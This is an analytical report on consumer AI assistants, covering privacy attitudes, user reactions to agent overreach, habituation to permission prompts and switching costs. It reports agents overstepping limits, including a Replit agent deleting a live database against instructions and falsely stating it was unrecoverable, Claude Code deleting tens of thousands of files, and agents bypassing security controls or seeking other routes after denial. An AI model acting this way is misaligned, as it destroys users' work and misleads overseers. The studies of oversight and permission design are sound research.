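*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey about AI assistants of 1,999 US adults who had used one in the past month. Zou works for Profound, a company that tracks how AI assistants present brands, so this is industry research. Zou recruited the participants through Prolific, an online panel of paid participants, and weighted their answers to match the age and education of American AI users.

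ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of them and Gemini for 25%. Four in five had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% relied on different assistants for different tasks. People who had used a product trusted it more. Of those who used Claude, 76% ranked it among their three most trusted platforms, compared with 41% of those who had only heard of it. Using an assistant may build trust, or people may choose one they already trust, and a single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

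Users of AI assistants show the familiar gap between stated privacy concerns and action. More than 80% said they were concerned about how providers use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy protection. About 60% did not know whether their assistant trains on their conversations. Concern hardly varied with age, but the oldest users were half as likely as the youngest to know about training.

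Zou counted how many of five protective steps each person had taken: using temporary chats, deleting history, changing memory settings, using the assistant while signed out, and paying for a plan for privacy reasons. Other things equal, people who knew their assistant's training policy had taken 0.34 more steps than people who did not. Each additional point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with 0.17 more steps. Zou concludes that knowledge predicts protective action better than concern does.

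The two numbers are not directly comparable, though, because the first covers the full difference between knowing and not knowing, while the second covers only one of the four steps on the concern scale. Going from the lowest level of concern to the highest would predict about 0.67 more protective steps, twice the effect of knowledge. In practice, concern does little to distinguish users because most are already near the top of the scale.

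The direction of cause is also uncertain, because someone who opens the settings to delete a conversation may learn about the training policy there. The model's factors together explain only 18% of the variation in protective steps. Providers could test whether knowing the policy leads users to take these steps by telling a random selection of users about it and watching what they do.

Some people act on their privacy concerns by not using AI for certain tasks. When Zou asked people why they did not use AI for a given task, concern about data use was the leading reason for avoiding it for personal advice, while cost was the leading reason for coding. A count of cancellations would miss the people who avoided AI over data use, because they decided against using it for the task before any assistant could misuse their data.

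To put a dollar value on privacy, Zou used a choice experiment. Each person made six choices between two invented plans, with the option of taking neither. The plans differed in monthly price, in whether humans reviewed conversations, in whether the provider used conversations for training, and in whether answers contained sponsored content. The experiment never asks anyone what privacy is worth. It varies the features and the price independently, and a statistical model then estimates how much each one reduces a plan's chance of being someone's choice. The dollar value comes from a ratio:

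willingness to pay to avoid a feature = effect of the feature ÷ effect of a $1 increase in price

Willingness to pay is the most a person would give for something, here per month. The estimate for avoiding human review was $11.20, which means that review put people off as much as adding $11.20 to the price did. Avoiding sponsored answers was worth $6.46, and keeping conversations out of training was worth $2.97. Avoiding human review was worth $9.45 for tasks that were not sensitive and $15.24 for highly sensitive ones.

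Hypothetical choices can overstate such values because nobody in the experiment pays. If people care less about price when the money isn't real, the estimated effect of price is too small. Each dollar value is calculated by dividing by that effect, so every value comes out too large. If real customers were twice as sensitive to price and felt the same about the features, $11.20 would fall to $5.60. The experiment also puts the privacy terms next to the price, where they are hard to miss, and people in earlier experiments paid for privacy only when it was that prominent. Zou therefore describes the figures as relative valuations, not market prices.

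There are other reasons to doubt that users would pay $11.20. Only a quarter of ChatGPT's users pay for a personal plan. Zou's calculation also leaves out the choices in which people took neither plan, so it applies only to people who would accept one of the two. As Acquisti and colleagues point out about earlier studies of this type, the method does not separate what people would pay to gain privacy from what they would demand to give it up, and the gift card experiment showed that these amounts can be far apart.

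The order of the values is more reliable than their size, because an error in the estimated price effect would inflate them all by the same factor. People minded a human reading their conversations nearly four times as much as they minded a model training on them. An agent that looks through a bank account to plan a trip may therefore bother its user less than one that sends the bank statement to a colleague, even if neither had permission. This is an inference from people's feelings about chatbots, because none of the plans in the experiment described an agent that acts without permission.

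### When an agent does the sharing

Guo and colleagues tested whether people set different limits on what can be shared when an AI agent speaks for them. Each of the 169 participants considered ten situations, such as telling a mutual friend about someone's recent trauma, and judged nine versions of the message. The versions ranged from vague to detailed and from anonymous to fully identifying. In half the conditions, a person sent the message, and in the other half, that person's AI agent sent it automatically.

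Participants did not accept significantly fewer messages overall when an agent was the sender, but they were less willing to let it identify anyone. When the message concerned the participant's own affairs, acceptance of versions that named them fell by about 24 percentage points, except for the most detailed version, where the drop was not statistically significant. People who imagined receiving news about someone else were somewhat more accepting of detail from an agent, as long as the message did not reveal who it was about. The study asked only what people would feel comfortable with. Its situations came from a collection of privacy violations, so it is weak evidence about routine messages.

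In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had an agent speak for each of 450 people in a group chat with simulated colleagues or relatives. The participants had first supplied real personal information, including things they did not want the others in the chat to know. Some agents had access to all of this information, some only to what the participant was happy to share, and some to none.

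People whose agent had full access were more concerned about privacy, trusted the agent less and were less willing to use it. Concern rose less when the agent held messages for approval only if it detected something sensitive in them. An agent that sent everything on its own caused about as much concern as one that asked about every message.

Participants in this experiment had just told the researchers what they wanted to keep secret, and then watched an agent talk in front of the people they wanted to keep it from. Few real users see so clearly what their agent does with their data. The session also lasted only 12 to 15 minutes, so even an agent with full access to their personal data could save them very little work. A user whose agent has handled their mail for six months has more to lose by being cautious.

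## What do users do after an agent oversteps?

Anyone who uses an agent long enough will probably see it overstep. They can then quit, cut back its permissions, watch it more closely or carry on as before. A series of psychology experiments suggests that many would quit. People who use agents heavily mostly say they carry on, but surveys of current users leave out everyone who has already quit.

### Algorithm aversion

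In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey paid people for accurate forecasts, such as how well students would do at a business school. Participants chose whether to be paid for the accuracy of a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, either their own or another participant's. Some first watched the model make practice forecasts. It made mistakes but was more accurate than the humans. Participants who had watched it were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had seen it beat the human. People also lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made similar mistakes.

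A user who reacted to an agent this way might drop it after one bad incident and go back to doing the work more slowly by hand. Later experiments suggest this is less likely. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same three researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) that people often gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. In *Watch Me Improve* (2021), Benedikt Berger and colleagues found that people relied less on an algorithm than on a human after seeing both make mistakes, but that this effect disappeared if they could see the algorithm learn.

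Agent users are more like the participants who could adjust the forecasting model than those who couldn't, because they can correct an agent, give it new instructions or take away a permission. But the experiments only tested reactions to inaccurate forecasts. If people resent an agent that ignores a limit they set more than one that gets a number wrong, the experiments understate how strongly users would react to overreach.

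### What experienced users report

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected public complaints about agents and then asked experienced users about the same kinds of failure. The complaints came from 163,487 posts in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. The researchers looked for cases in which an agent had carried out a task in a way its user did not expect, leaving out service outages and tasks that were too hard for the agent. They sorted these cases into 23 kinds of failure. A language model then searched all the posts and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 of them. In a check against human judgments, the model was rarely wrong about the failures it flagged but missed about a third of those present.

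Five of the 23 categories are close to overreach:

- doing work outside the task
- taking a consequential step without asking
- bypassing a security control
- stepping outside an assigned role, for example by rewriting a document when the user wanted advice
- creating unnecessary sub-agents or giving them too much power

Together they account for about 14% of the failures. Another 13% are violations of an explicit instruction, and many of those would count as overreach too. The most common complaint, at 15%, was that an agent kept running without making progress. Complaints that an agent took a consequential step without asking were more than three times as common as complaints that an agent asked for permission too often.

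People post about what annoys them, so these shares do not measure how often each failure happens. In July and August 2026, Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 people who often delegated work to agents. Nearly half were software engineers and about a third were researchers. Each participant read short scenarios, based on real posts, that illustrated five of the 23 failures, and said whether they had experienced each kind of failure. They also rated each one from 1 to 5 on how serious it was, how easy it was to notice, and how likely they would be to delegate again.

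This produced 365 sets of ratings. Of these, 187 came from participants who had experienced the failure, 114 from participants who had not experienced it but found it plausible, and 64 from participants who had not experienced it and found it implausible. The table shows how ratings from participants who had not experienced a failure differed from ratings by those who had, after adjusting for differences between participants and between failures.

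| Participant's view of the failure | Seriousness | Ease of noticing | Willingness to delegate again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible, but not experienced | +0.60 | −0.48 | −0.87 |
| Implausible | +0.84 | −0.34 | −0.98 |

All of these differences except the −0.34 are statistically significant. People who had only imagined a plausible failure were almost a point less willing to delegate again than people who had experienced one, and they considered the failure more serious.

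This finding and those of the forecasting experiments can both be true, because the studies compared different groups. Dietvorst and colleagues compared people who had seen a model make mistakes with people who had not seen it perform at all. Mittal and colleagues compared people who had experienced a failure with people who had just read a vivid account of one. Experiencing an overreach could therefore lower users' trust in an agent but still put them off less than reading about it would.

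### The price of carrying on

Participants also described what they did, or would do, about each failure. The most common long-term remedy was to change the agent's instructions, at 36% of the total. People tended to change the agent's permissions when it had exceeded its authority, and to check its work themselves when it had misreported it. Those who had experienced a failure tended to choose new instructions and manual checks, while those who had only imagined one were more likely to suggest restricting permissions. The analysis has no separate category for quitting the agent, so anyone who proposed it would have been counted under "other".

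After an agent exceeded its authority, one participant threw away all of its changes and did the repair by hand. The participant now reviews every change before accepting it and no longer relies on the agent's own summary, but rated the failure only "slightly serious" and was "somewhat likely" to delegate again. One Reddit poster complained that supervising an agent made a job take several times longer than doing it alone.

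In the rule for staying or leaving, this extra work lowers V, the agent's monthly value to the user. Suppose an agent saves someone ten hours a month, and after an overreach they spend three hours a month checking its work. The checking takes up 30% of the time saved, but the provider loses no revenue if the user keeps paying the same subscription.

### The failures people fear are the ones they expect to miss

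Across the 23 categories, participants generally rated failures as more serious when they thought the failures would be harder to notice. The correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exact opposites. Mittal and colleagues suggest that people judge a failure partly by how little of the agent's behavior they can see, which would explain some of the correlation.

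On average, people rated bypassing security controls most serious (4.24), followed by exposing information (4.14). Bypassing security controls also made them least willing to delegate in future, with an average willingness of 2.14. But only 5 of the 17 people who rated it had experienced it, as far as they knew, and only 1 of 14 had experienced an exposure of information. Excessive requests for permission averaged just 1.93 for seriousness.

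Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, so small differences between categories mean little. The overall pattern is still bad for market discipline, because people are least likely to find out about the kind of overreach that is most likely to make them stop delegating.

### Why experience might make a failure seem milder

After a first incident, users may learn how to undo the damage, which instructions to add and where to look for trouble, so the next one worries them less. Experienced users described practical remedies that fit this explanation. If this is the main explanation, users will be annoyed and check the agent's work more for a while after it overreaches, but few will leave.

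Mittal and colleagues compare their result to the description–experience gap, a finding from gambling research that people tend to give a rare outcome more weight when they read its probability than when they learn it through repeated trials. One reason is that a short series of trials often doesn't include the rare outcome. That can't explain the views of people who have already experienced the failure, but they also remember the times their agent behaved well, which a 150-word scenario leaves out.

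Survivorship bias could produce the same result without anyone's attitude changing. Suppose two people would both quit if an agent bypassed a security control. It happens to one of them, who quits and so is missing from a survey of current users. The other, who hasn't experienced it, is still in the survey and says it would be a reason to stop delegating. People who wouldn't quit over it stay in the sample either way. Users who have experienced the failure then look more tolerant than those who haven't, because the less tolerant people who experienced it have left.

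Roughly 30% of the people who experienced the failure would need to have quit, and so be missing from the survey, to account for the whole gap. This assumes that average willingness is 3 among people who have only imagined the failure and 3.87 among those who have experienced it, which matches the gap in the survey. It also assumes that everyone who quit would have answered 1, the lowest rating (0.7 × 3.87 + 0.3 × 1 ≈ 3).

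Thirty percent seems too high for most of the 23 failures. The most common included flattery and giving in too easily to the user's opinion, and few people would give up a useful agent over those. The figure is more plausible for serious overreach. Only five people in the survey had experienced a bypassed security control, which is too few to show whether the general pattern holds in such cases.

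Two simpler explanations could also contribute. The failures people had experienced may have been milder than the ones in the scenarios. Delegating more also exposes people to more failures, so their willingness to delegate may explain their experience of failures, rather than the other way around.

### How to tell the explanations apart

In an experiment, researchers would have to choose at random who experiences an overreach, and keep track of the people who quit. They could recruit people who are about to start using an agent and who accept that it may sometimes misbehave. For a third of them, the agent would once do something unauthorized but reversible, such as moving a meeting. Another third would read a description of the same event, and the rest would neither experience it nor read about it. The researchers would record how much each person delegates over the next six months, counting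 anyone who quits as delegating nothing.

If survivorship explains the survey result, people who experienced the overreach will delegate no more than people who read about it, and will appear to delegate more only when the researchers drop those who quit from the analysis. If the description–experience gap explains it, they will delegate more than the readers even before they have had time to develop remedies. If people learn to cope, delegation will fall after the incident and then recover, and teaching half of the affected users how to limit and check the agent should make that half's delegation recover faster.

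Providers could learn much of this from their own records. They could measure how cancellations and permission settings changed after an incident, then compare those changes with the changes among similar users who didn't have one. Outside researchers could ask the people who wrote the 4,367 Reddit posts whether they still use the same agent. Some would not reply, but the sample would at least include people who had quit.

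### Regretting work that went well

Overreach can upset people even when nothing goes wrong. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) use the term "delegation regret" for dissatisfaction with an agent that did more than the user would have authorized, rather than one that made an error. They paid 20 computer science students at Virginia Tech to complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails. None had used it before, and they worked with invented documents and a test email account.

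In one task, the agent drafted an email to a professor and sent it without showing it to the student first. All 20 students criticized this. Their average trust in the agent was 3.10 out of 5 for the email, compared with 3.80 or more for the other four tasks. They rated their wish for the agent to ask before acting at 4.65 for the email, and no higher than 2.85 for any other task. One student thought it was risky to let the agent send the email unchecked, but added that "it did a good job with the information provided".

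The stakes did not explain the reaction. In the task the researchers considered the most consequential of the five, the agent had to identify the right version of an assignment to submit for a grade. The students' trust was 3.80, and their wish for the agent to ask first was only 2.40. They could still check the file before submitting it, but they couldn't take back a sent email.

The task instructions were to draft and send the email, so sending it was not a clear case of overreach. One student acknowledged telling the agent to send it but still thought it should have waited for a final review. The students also gave the email the lowest score for success, at 3.70, so some of their dissatisfaction may have been with the email itself. The schedule-planning task is a better example, because the agent saved a file in the student's folder that nobody had asked for. This surprised 8 of the 20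 students, even though they generally thought the schedule was good.

The students' reactions are some evidence that real people mind harmless overreach, as the imagined Emily did, but after the session none of them refused to use the agent at all. Nine would limit it to low-risk personal tasks, and seven would use it for many everyday tasks. They agreed strongly (4.45 out of 5) that they would use it if it had the right safeguards.

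Pochampally and colleagues expect the reaction to be stronger when real accounts are at stake. It could also weaken as people get used to the agent, or once the agent saves them several hours a week. A 45-minute session can't show which effect is larger. All the students also did the tasks in the same order, so the second task may have surprised them partly because they were still learning what the agent could do.

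### What four users did next

Surveys record what people expect to do. News reports about agents that deleted files or data describe real losses, but reporters seldom check a few months later whether the people affected still use the agent.

After Summer Yue posted about the emails that OpenClaw deleted in February 2026, a developer on X asked whether the incident was a deliberate test or a rookie mistake. Yue called it a rookie mistake, according to TechCrunch. It is unclear whether Yue has let an agent into that inbox again.

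In September 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. According to InternetUA, the agent had 11 repair jobs to do on software for analysing stock-options data, and the first ten went well. For the last, it had to rebuild a test copy of the project without touching the original. According to a Russian news report, *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026), the agent wrote its own script to clear out the old copy, which contained 614 links to folders elsewhere on the disk. The script followed the links and deleted the original files, along with part of the project's saved history. The developer had no other up-to-date copy. No one has independently confirmed the loss.

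The developer's post on Reddit drew more than 1,400 replies in five days. According to a bot that summarized the discussion, the consensus was that the developer had failed to follow basic working practices. Many replies recommended backups. A provider has less to fear from a public complaint if other customers blame the person complaining. The post has since disappeared, and whether the developer went back to Claude Code is unknown.

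In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages of some old lecture notes. When he came back from lunch, it had deleted a current syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law (Cross, 2026, *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*). He recovered everything from earlier versions kept by Dropbox. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that Baude shared the story as a public service announcement, a form of voice directed at other users as much as at Anthropic. It is not known whether he stopped using Claude, restricted it or just made sure his backups worked.

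Backups protect users against deletion and make it easier to stay with an agent that oversteps. In the rule for staying or leaving, they reduce L, the loss from an overreach, without making the agent any better. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer who had just bought the Pro plan complained that Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, had deleted files outside the project. The customer recovered the data from backups. Backups don't help when an agent reads or sends something it shouldn't, because they can't make the information secret again.

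Jason Lemkin, the one user whose later behavior is well documented, kept using an AI agent after it deleted his app's live database. In July 2025, Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, was building the app with an agent from the coding company Replit. The agent deleted the database after he had told it to make no more changes, and its messages wrongly indicated that the data could not be restored. The Register reported that Lemkin publicly asked how anyone could use Replit for a live product if it ignored orders and deleted databases. In the following months, however, he wrote on SaaStr's website about more apps built with Replit and released to the public.

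Before the incident, Lemkin had enjoyed the product and spent more than $600 on it in a few days, on top of a $25 monthly plan. Afterward, Lemkin received a public apology from Replit's chief executive, a refund offer and a promise of technical changes, which most customers could not expect. There is a public record of what happened next because Lemkin writes about software for a living. When a customer quietly cancels after a similar incident, only the provider has a record of it.

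## Do users refuse overreach when asked, and does repetition wear them down?

Lemkin and the others learned what their agents had done only afterwards. A permission prompt lets users object beforehand, and denying an action takes one click, which is much easier than cancelling a subscription. If users often refuse overreach when prompted, they evidently mind it. If they approve whatever appears, they have authorized actions they never requested and have little reason to complain later.

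### Seven requests beyond the task

Yan tested this in August 2026 on 113 US adults who did not work in software. Each supervised a scripted assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. The day's goals required 11 of these, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, and the other seven went beyond the goals. Every prompt described the action in plain words, including the data, recipient or amount of money involved.

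Each participant worked under one of the three permission designs introduced earlier. One group of 34 people chose whether to allow or deny each of the 18 actions. For a second group of 44, a model let eight actions through and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the goals. The remaining 35 people first set a rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action, and saw a prompt only where their rule was "ask". The table shows how often people approved the seven overreach actions when a prompt appeared.

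| Overreach action | Every action shown | Model screened first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
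| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

People clearly read the prompts, since they treated a phone call to the airport very differently from a public post. The first group approved only 32% of the overreaching actions other than the phone call. As with Apple's tracking prompt, many people refuse when refusing is easy and doesn't deprive them of anything they wanted.

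An approval is harder to interpret. An agent that asks first and gets a yes has not overreached in the sense used here, because the user has authorized the action. Yan labeled prompts as overreach based only on the day's goals, and some participants may have wanted the travel insurance they approved. Other approvals contradicted answers participants had given a few minutes earlier, before the simulated day began, about what an assistant should do by itself, ask about or never do. In the group with rules, 56 of the overreach prompts concerned something the person had said an assistant should never do, and people approved 24 of them. They may have changed their minds once they saw the details, but Yan did not ask them why they approved.

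### Why "ask" was a weak rule

The people who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Even for private information, 23 of 35 chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". Choosing "ask" was reasonable for people who didn't know what would come up that day, but it postponed the decision until the agent was waiting for an answer. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, 133 did so because the user clicked "allow".

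The 67% approval rate overstates this group's leniency because it leaves out actions that people had already ruled out with "never". If those count as refusals and automatic approvals count as approvals, 60% of the overreach went ahead, compared with 40% and 46% in the other two groups. The group that wrote its own rules was still the least protected, although its members felt about as much in control as everyone else.

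The group that saw all 18 prompts approved the least overreach, and the group with rules, which saw about 11 on average, approved the most. This doesn't fit the idea that each extra prompt makes people more compliant. The designs differed in other ways too, so the number of prompts may not have caused the difference. Perhaps people relax when a prompt shows that their own rule is working, but nobody has tested that.

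The experiment has several weaknesses. The money and messages were imaginary, so people may have approved actions carelessly, or refused them readily because they weren't giving up a real lounge pass. Yan alone designed the day, decided which actions counted as overreach and analysed the results. Yan also recruited extra people late on for the group with rules only, so not everyone was assigned at random. Among the 94 people who remained from the first, fully randomized round, the group with rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the group that saw every action, compared with 20 points less in the full sample. The late recruits therefore did not create the result, but only 16 of the 94 were in the group with rules.

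### How a prompt stops working

A session of about 11 minutes can't show what happens after hundreds of prompts. Habituation means responding less to a signal, such as a warning, as it recurs. With permission prompts, it would develop roughly as follows. The user reads the first few because they are unfamiliar. Nearly all concern harmless actions, so clicking "allow" has no bad consequences, while clicking "deny" holds up the work. Soon the user recognizes the box by its shape and clicks "allow" before reading the text. When a dangerous request arrives in the same box, the user allows that too.

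Trust and fatigue also make users more likely to approve requests. A user who has watched an agent behave well for months may see less risk and check less. A user tired from making too many decisions in one sitting takes the easiest option, even if the prompt is unfamiliar.

Checking less can be sensible. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in 1,000 is harmful, that reading a request takes ten seconds and that the user's time is worth $60 an hour. Reading all 1,000 then costs about $167 in time, which is worth paying to avoid a $500 loss but not a $100 one. This suggests a way to distinguish users who are deliberately saving effort from those who are habituated. Deliberate users will start reading again when the agent gets access to a bank account, while habituated users will keep clicking because the box looks the same as before.

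### Consent dialogs, phone permissions and security warnings

Research on automatic consent predates AI agents. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool one of 12 versions of a consent dialog. Fewer people consented when the request was polite or the buttons made clear that they had a choice. The more the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more people accepted it blindly. Böhme and Köpsell think people had clicked through so many licence agreements that they accepted anything similar. This is plausible, especially since users of a privacy tool probably care more than most about what they agree to. But the experiment varied the dialog's appearance, not how many dialogs people had seen before, so it is only indirect evidence of the effect of repetition.

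Android phones used to list an app's permissions on the last page before installation, where the user could accept them all or cancel. *Android Permissions* (2012), by Felt, Ha and colleagues, surveyed 308 Android users, and 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. The researchers also watched 24 people install a coupon app. Four looked at the permissions, ten knew about them but didn't look, and ten didn't know the page listed any.

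Three of the ten who knew about the permissions said without prompting that they used to look at them but had stopped. One participant had gradually stopped worrying about location access because so many apps requested it. That fits habituation, but repetition could not have worn down the people who had never noticed the list. Paying attention would not have been enough anyway, since only 8 of 302 survey respondents (3%) correctly answered all three questions about what permissions allowed. Still, the warnings had some effect, because a fifth of the laboratory participants could describe a time they had cancelled an installation over permissions.

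Vance, Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues measured habituation more directly in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018). They recorded people's brain activity and eye movements as they saw security warnings over a five-day workweek. Attention fell with repeated warnings and only partly recovered overnight. In a second experiment, people saw permission warnings over three weeks as they installed apps on their own phones. They heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was much smaller for people whose warnings kept changing in appearance. Changing how a warning looks doesn't make the app safer, so better apps or growing trust in them can't easily explain the difference.

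In a field experiment with cookie banners, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) found that many users closed the banner without choosing, which left the decision to the default setting. When the banner did not steer them, users accepted all cookies more than half the time.

### What experienced users allow

The best usage data on agents come from Anthropic, which can follow whole sessions in Claude Code. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with around 750 sessions.

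Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They stopped it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions behind them. A turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step as beginners to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the increase as small.

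Anthropic's interpretation is reasonable for supervision in general, but the data provide little evidence about overreach. Users interrupted most often to supply technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some of those corrections may have been about unauthorized actions, but none of the five reasons Anthropic lists is specifically about them. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder tasks. Users can interrupt only if they are watching, and an interruption comes too late if the agent has already taken an unauthorized action, such as sending an email.

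Like the earlier finding on willingness to delegate again after a failure, this comparison may also be affected by survivorship bias. People who disliked the agent's behaviour may have quit long before their 750th session. Claude Code asked about each action by default at the time, so some users may have wanted automatic approval from the start and taken a while to find the setting.

Six months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, had reported 93%, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it calculated both figures the same way, so this may not be a real increase. Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point either bypassed the checks or clicked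 "don't ask again" for shell commands, typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer.

A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users have stopped reading, because users who read every request carefully would still approve 97% of them if 97% were harmless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting work, so they don't agree to everything. They may be shifting their attention to the decisions where it matters most. But a plan doesn't include the steps that the agent improvises later, and overreach often happens in those steps.

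Prompts can also be too unclear for users to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

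*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust. It also points out that agents look for another route when a user denies a request. Users who have seen this happen have less reason to refuse.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

To test whether people still read permission prompts, Anthropic had a research vendor run coding sessions with 1,053 paid testers in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated reviewer, a model that checks actions in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.

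Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is the closest thing to a direct measurement of prompts losing their effect on agent users. But Anthropic's post doesn't say whether the timing of the commands was randomized. If it wasn't, the testers who had seen 50 prompts may have been those who worked fast and read little from the start. Fatigue would also lower refusals within a single session.

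Even at the start, about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command, so repetition within the session explains only a small part of the failure. Some had probably picked up the habit of approving prompts from other software. Others may not have cared, because they knew that the project wasn't theirs and that someone was evaluating them. Yan's participants had nothing at stake either, but they refused most of the overreach when they saw every action. They read plain descriptions such as "Read your recent bank transactions" and had agreed to act as supervisors, while the testers were trying to finish a coding task. Those differences may matter more than the number of prompts, but the two experiments are too different to settle this.

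Anthropic was also arguing for its own product, since it published these figures to explain why an automated reviewer should replace manual approval by default. Discussing the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the independent developer Simon Willison accepts that confirmation fatigue is real but wants more independent verification of the company's claims about prompt injection.

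### The same reviewers over seven months

Following the same people over time avoids some of the problems with comparing new and experienced users. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) does this for 400 programmers who review code written by AI agents before it goes into a shared project. Each had done at least ten such reviews, for a total of 11,429. The study compares the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half. Approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of people's reviews.

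Approval of agents' code rose while approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. The agents' changes did not get smaller, so later ones were not obviously easier to check.

Yu and colleagues think habituation fits best, because reviewers who had merely come to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely as before. But comment counts are a poor measure of how closely someone inspects code, because reviewers comment when they find problems. If the agents wrote better code, equally careful reviewers would approve more of it and comment less. All the main agents received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure code quality and can't rule this explanation out. They found that approval rose more with a reviewer's own experience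 than with the date, which is some evidence against better code being the cause, but the two are hard to separate because reviewers gain experience over time.

Even in the last tenth of their reviews, these programmers approved only 42% of what they saw, so most were hardly rubber-stamping. Reviewing code also differs from approving actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that an agent's actions may leave no trace in the code it produces. A reviewer could check every line of code and never learn that the agent had read a private file while writing it.

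### How to tell habituation from trust, fatigue and better agents

Habituation, trust and fatigue all make people approve more, but they should respond differently when something changes. In their pure forms, they would have these effects on how often people refuse a dangerous request:

| What changes | Habituation | Earned trust | Fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt gets a new design | Refusals rise | No change | No change |
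| The user has a night's rest | Refusals partly recover | No change | Refusals recover |
| An unfamiliar agent uses the same prompt design | No change | Refusals rise | No change |

A provider could run all three tests in its own product. It would recruit volunteers when they first start using the agent and occasionally show them a harmless decoy in place of a real request, such as an offer to upload their private files to a public website. The provider would randomize when each decoy appeared and which volunteers got a new prompt design, a break or a different agent.

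The decoys would control for improvement in the agents. A better agent makes fewer bad requests, which raises the approval rate even if users are no less careful. But the decoys are equally bad in every session, so a fall in refusals of them would have to come from the users. To rule out selection, the provider would compare each person with their own earlier sessions and report separately on those who quit or turned off the prompts. If refusals of decoys fell among people who stayed, and recovered when the prompt looked different, habituation would be the best explanation.

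Such a test is getting harder to run on ordinary users. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have started with the automated reviewer deciding which actions to allow, unless the user had already chosen another default. In an earlier test by Anthropic, a version of that reviewer let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached. Users will not see a prompt for the actions it misses, so they cannot refuse them. They can still choose to approve each action themselves, but people who change a default to see more prompts are probably more cautious than most.

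## How costly is it to leave an agent?

A user who can't stop overreach at the prompt can still move to another provider, but moving takes time and effort. The harder it is to leave, the more overreach a provider can get away with. In the earlier example, agent B was worth $5 a month more than agent A after expected losses, and a one-off switching cost of $60 was enough to cancel a year of that advantage.

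### Bargains, then rip-offs

Paul Klemperer's *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (2005) says that a switching cost arises whenever a customer makes an investment specific to one seller and would have to repeat it for another. His examples include learning a software package, moving a bank account and collecting an airline's frequent flyer miles.

Once customers have made that investment, their seller can charge more than a rival would. Sellers know this in advance, so they compete hard for people who haven't yet committed to anyone. Farrell and Klemperer (2007), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, show how this works with two identical firms and one customer who buys in two periods. Neither firm can promise its second price in advance. If c₁ and c₂ are the costs of serving the customer in each period and s is the switching cost, then:

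first price = c₁ − s

second price = c₂ + s

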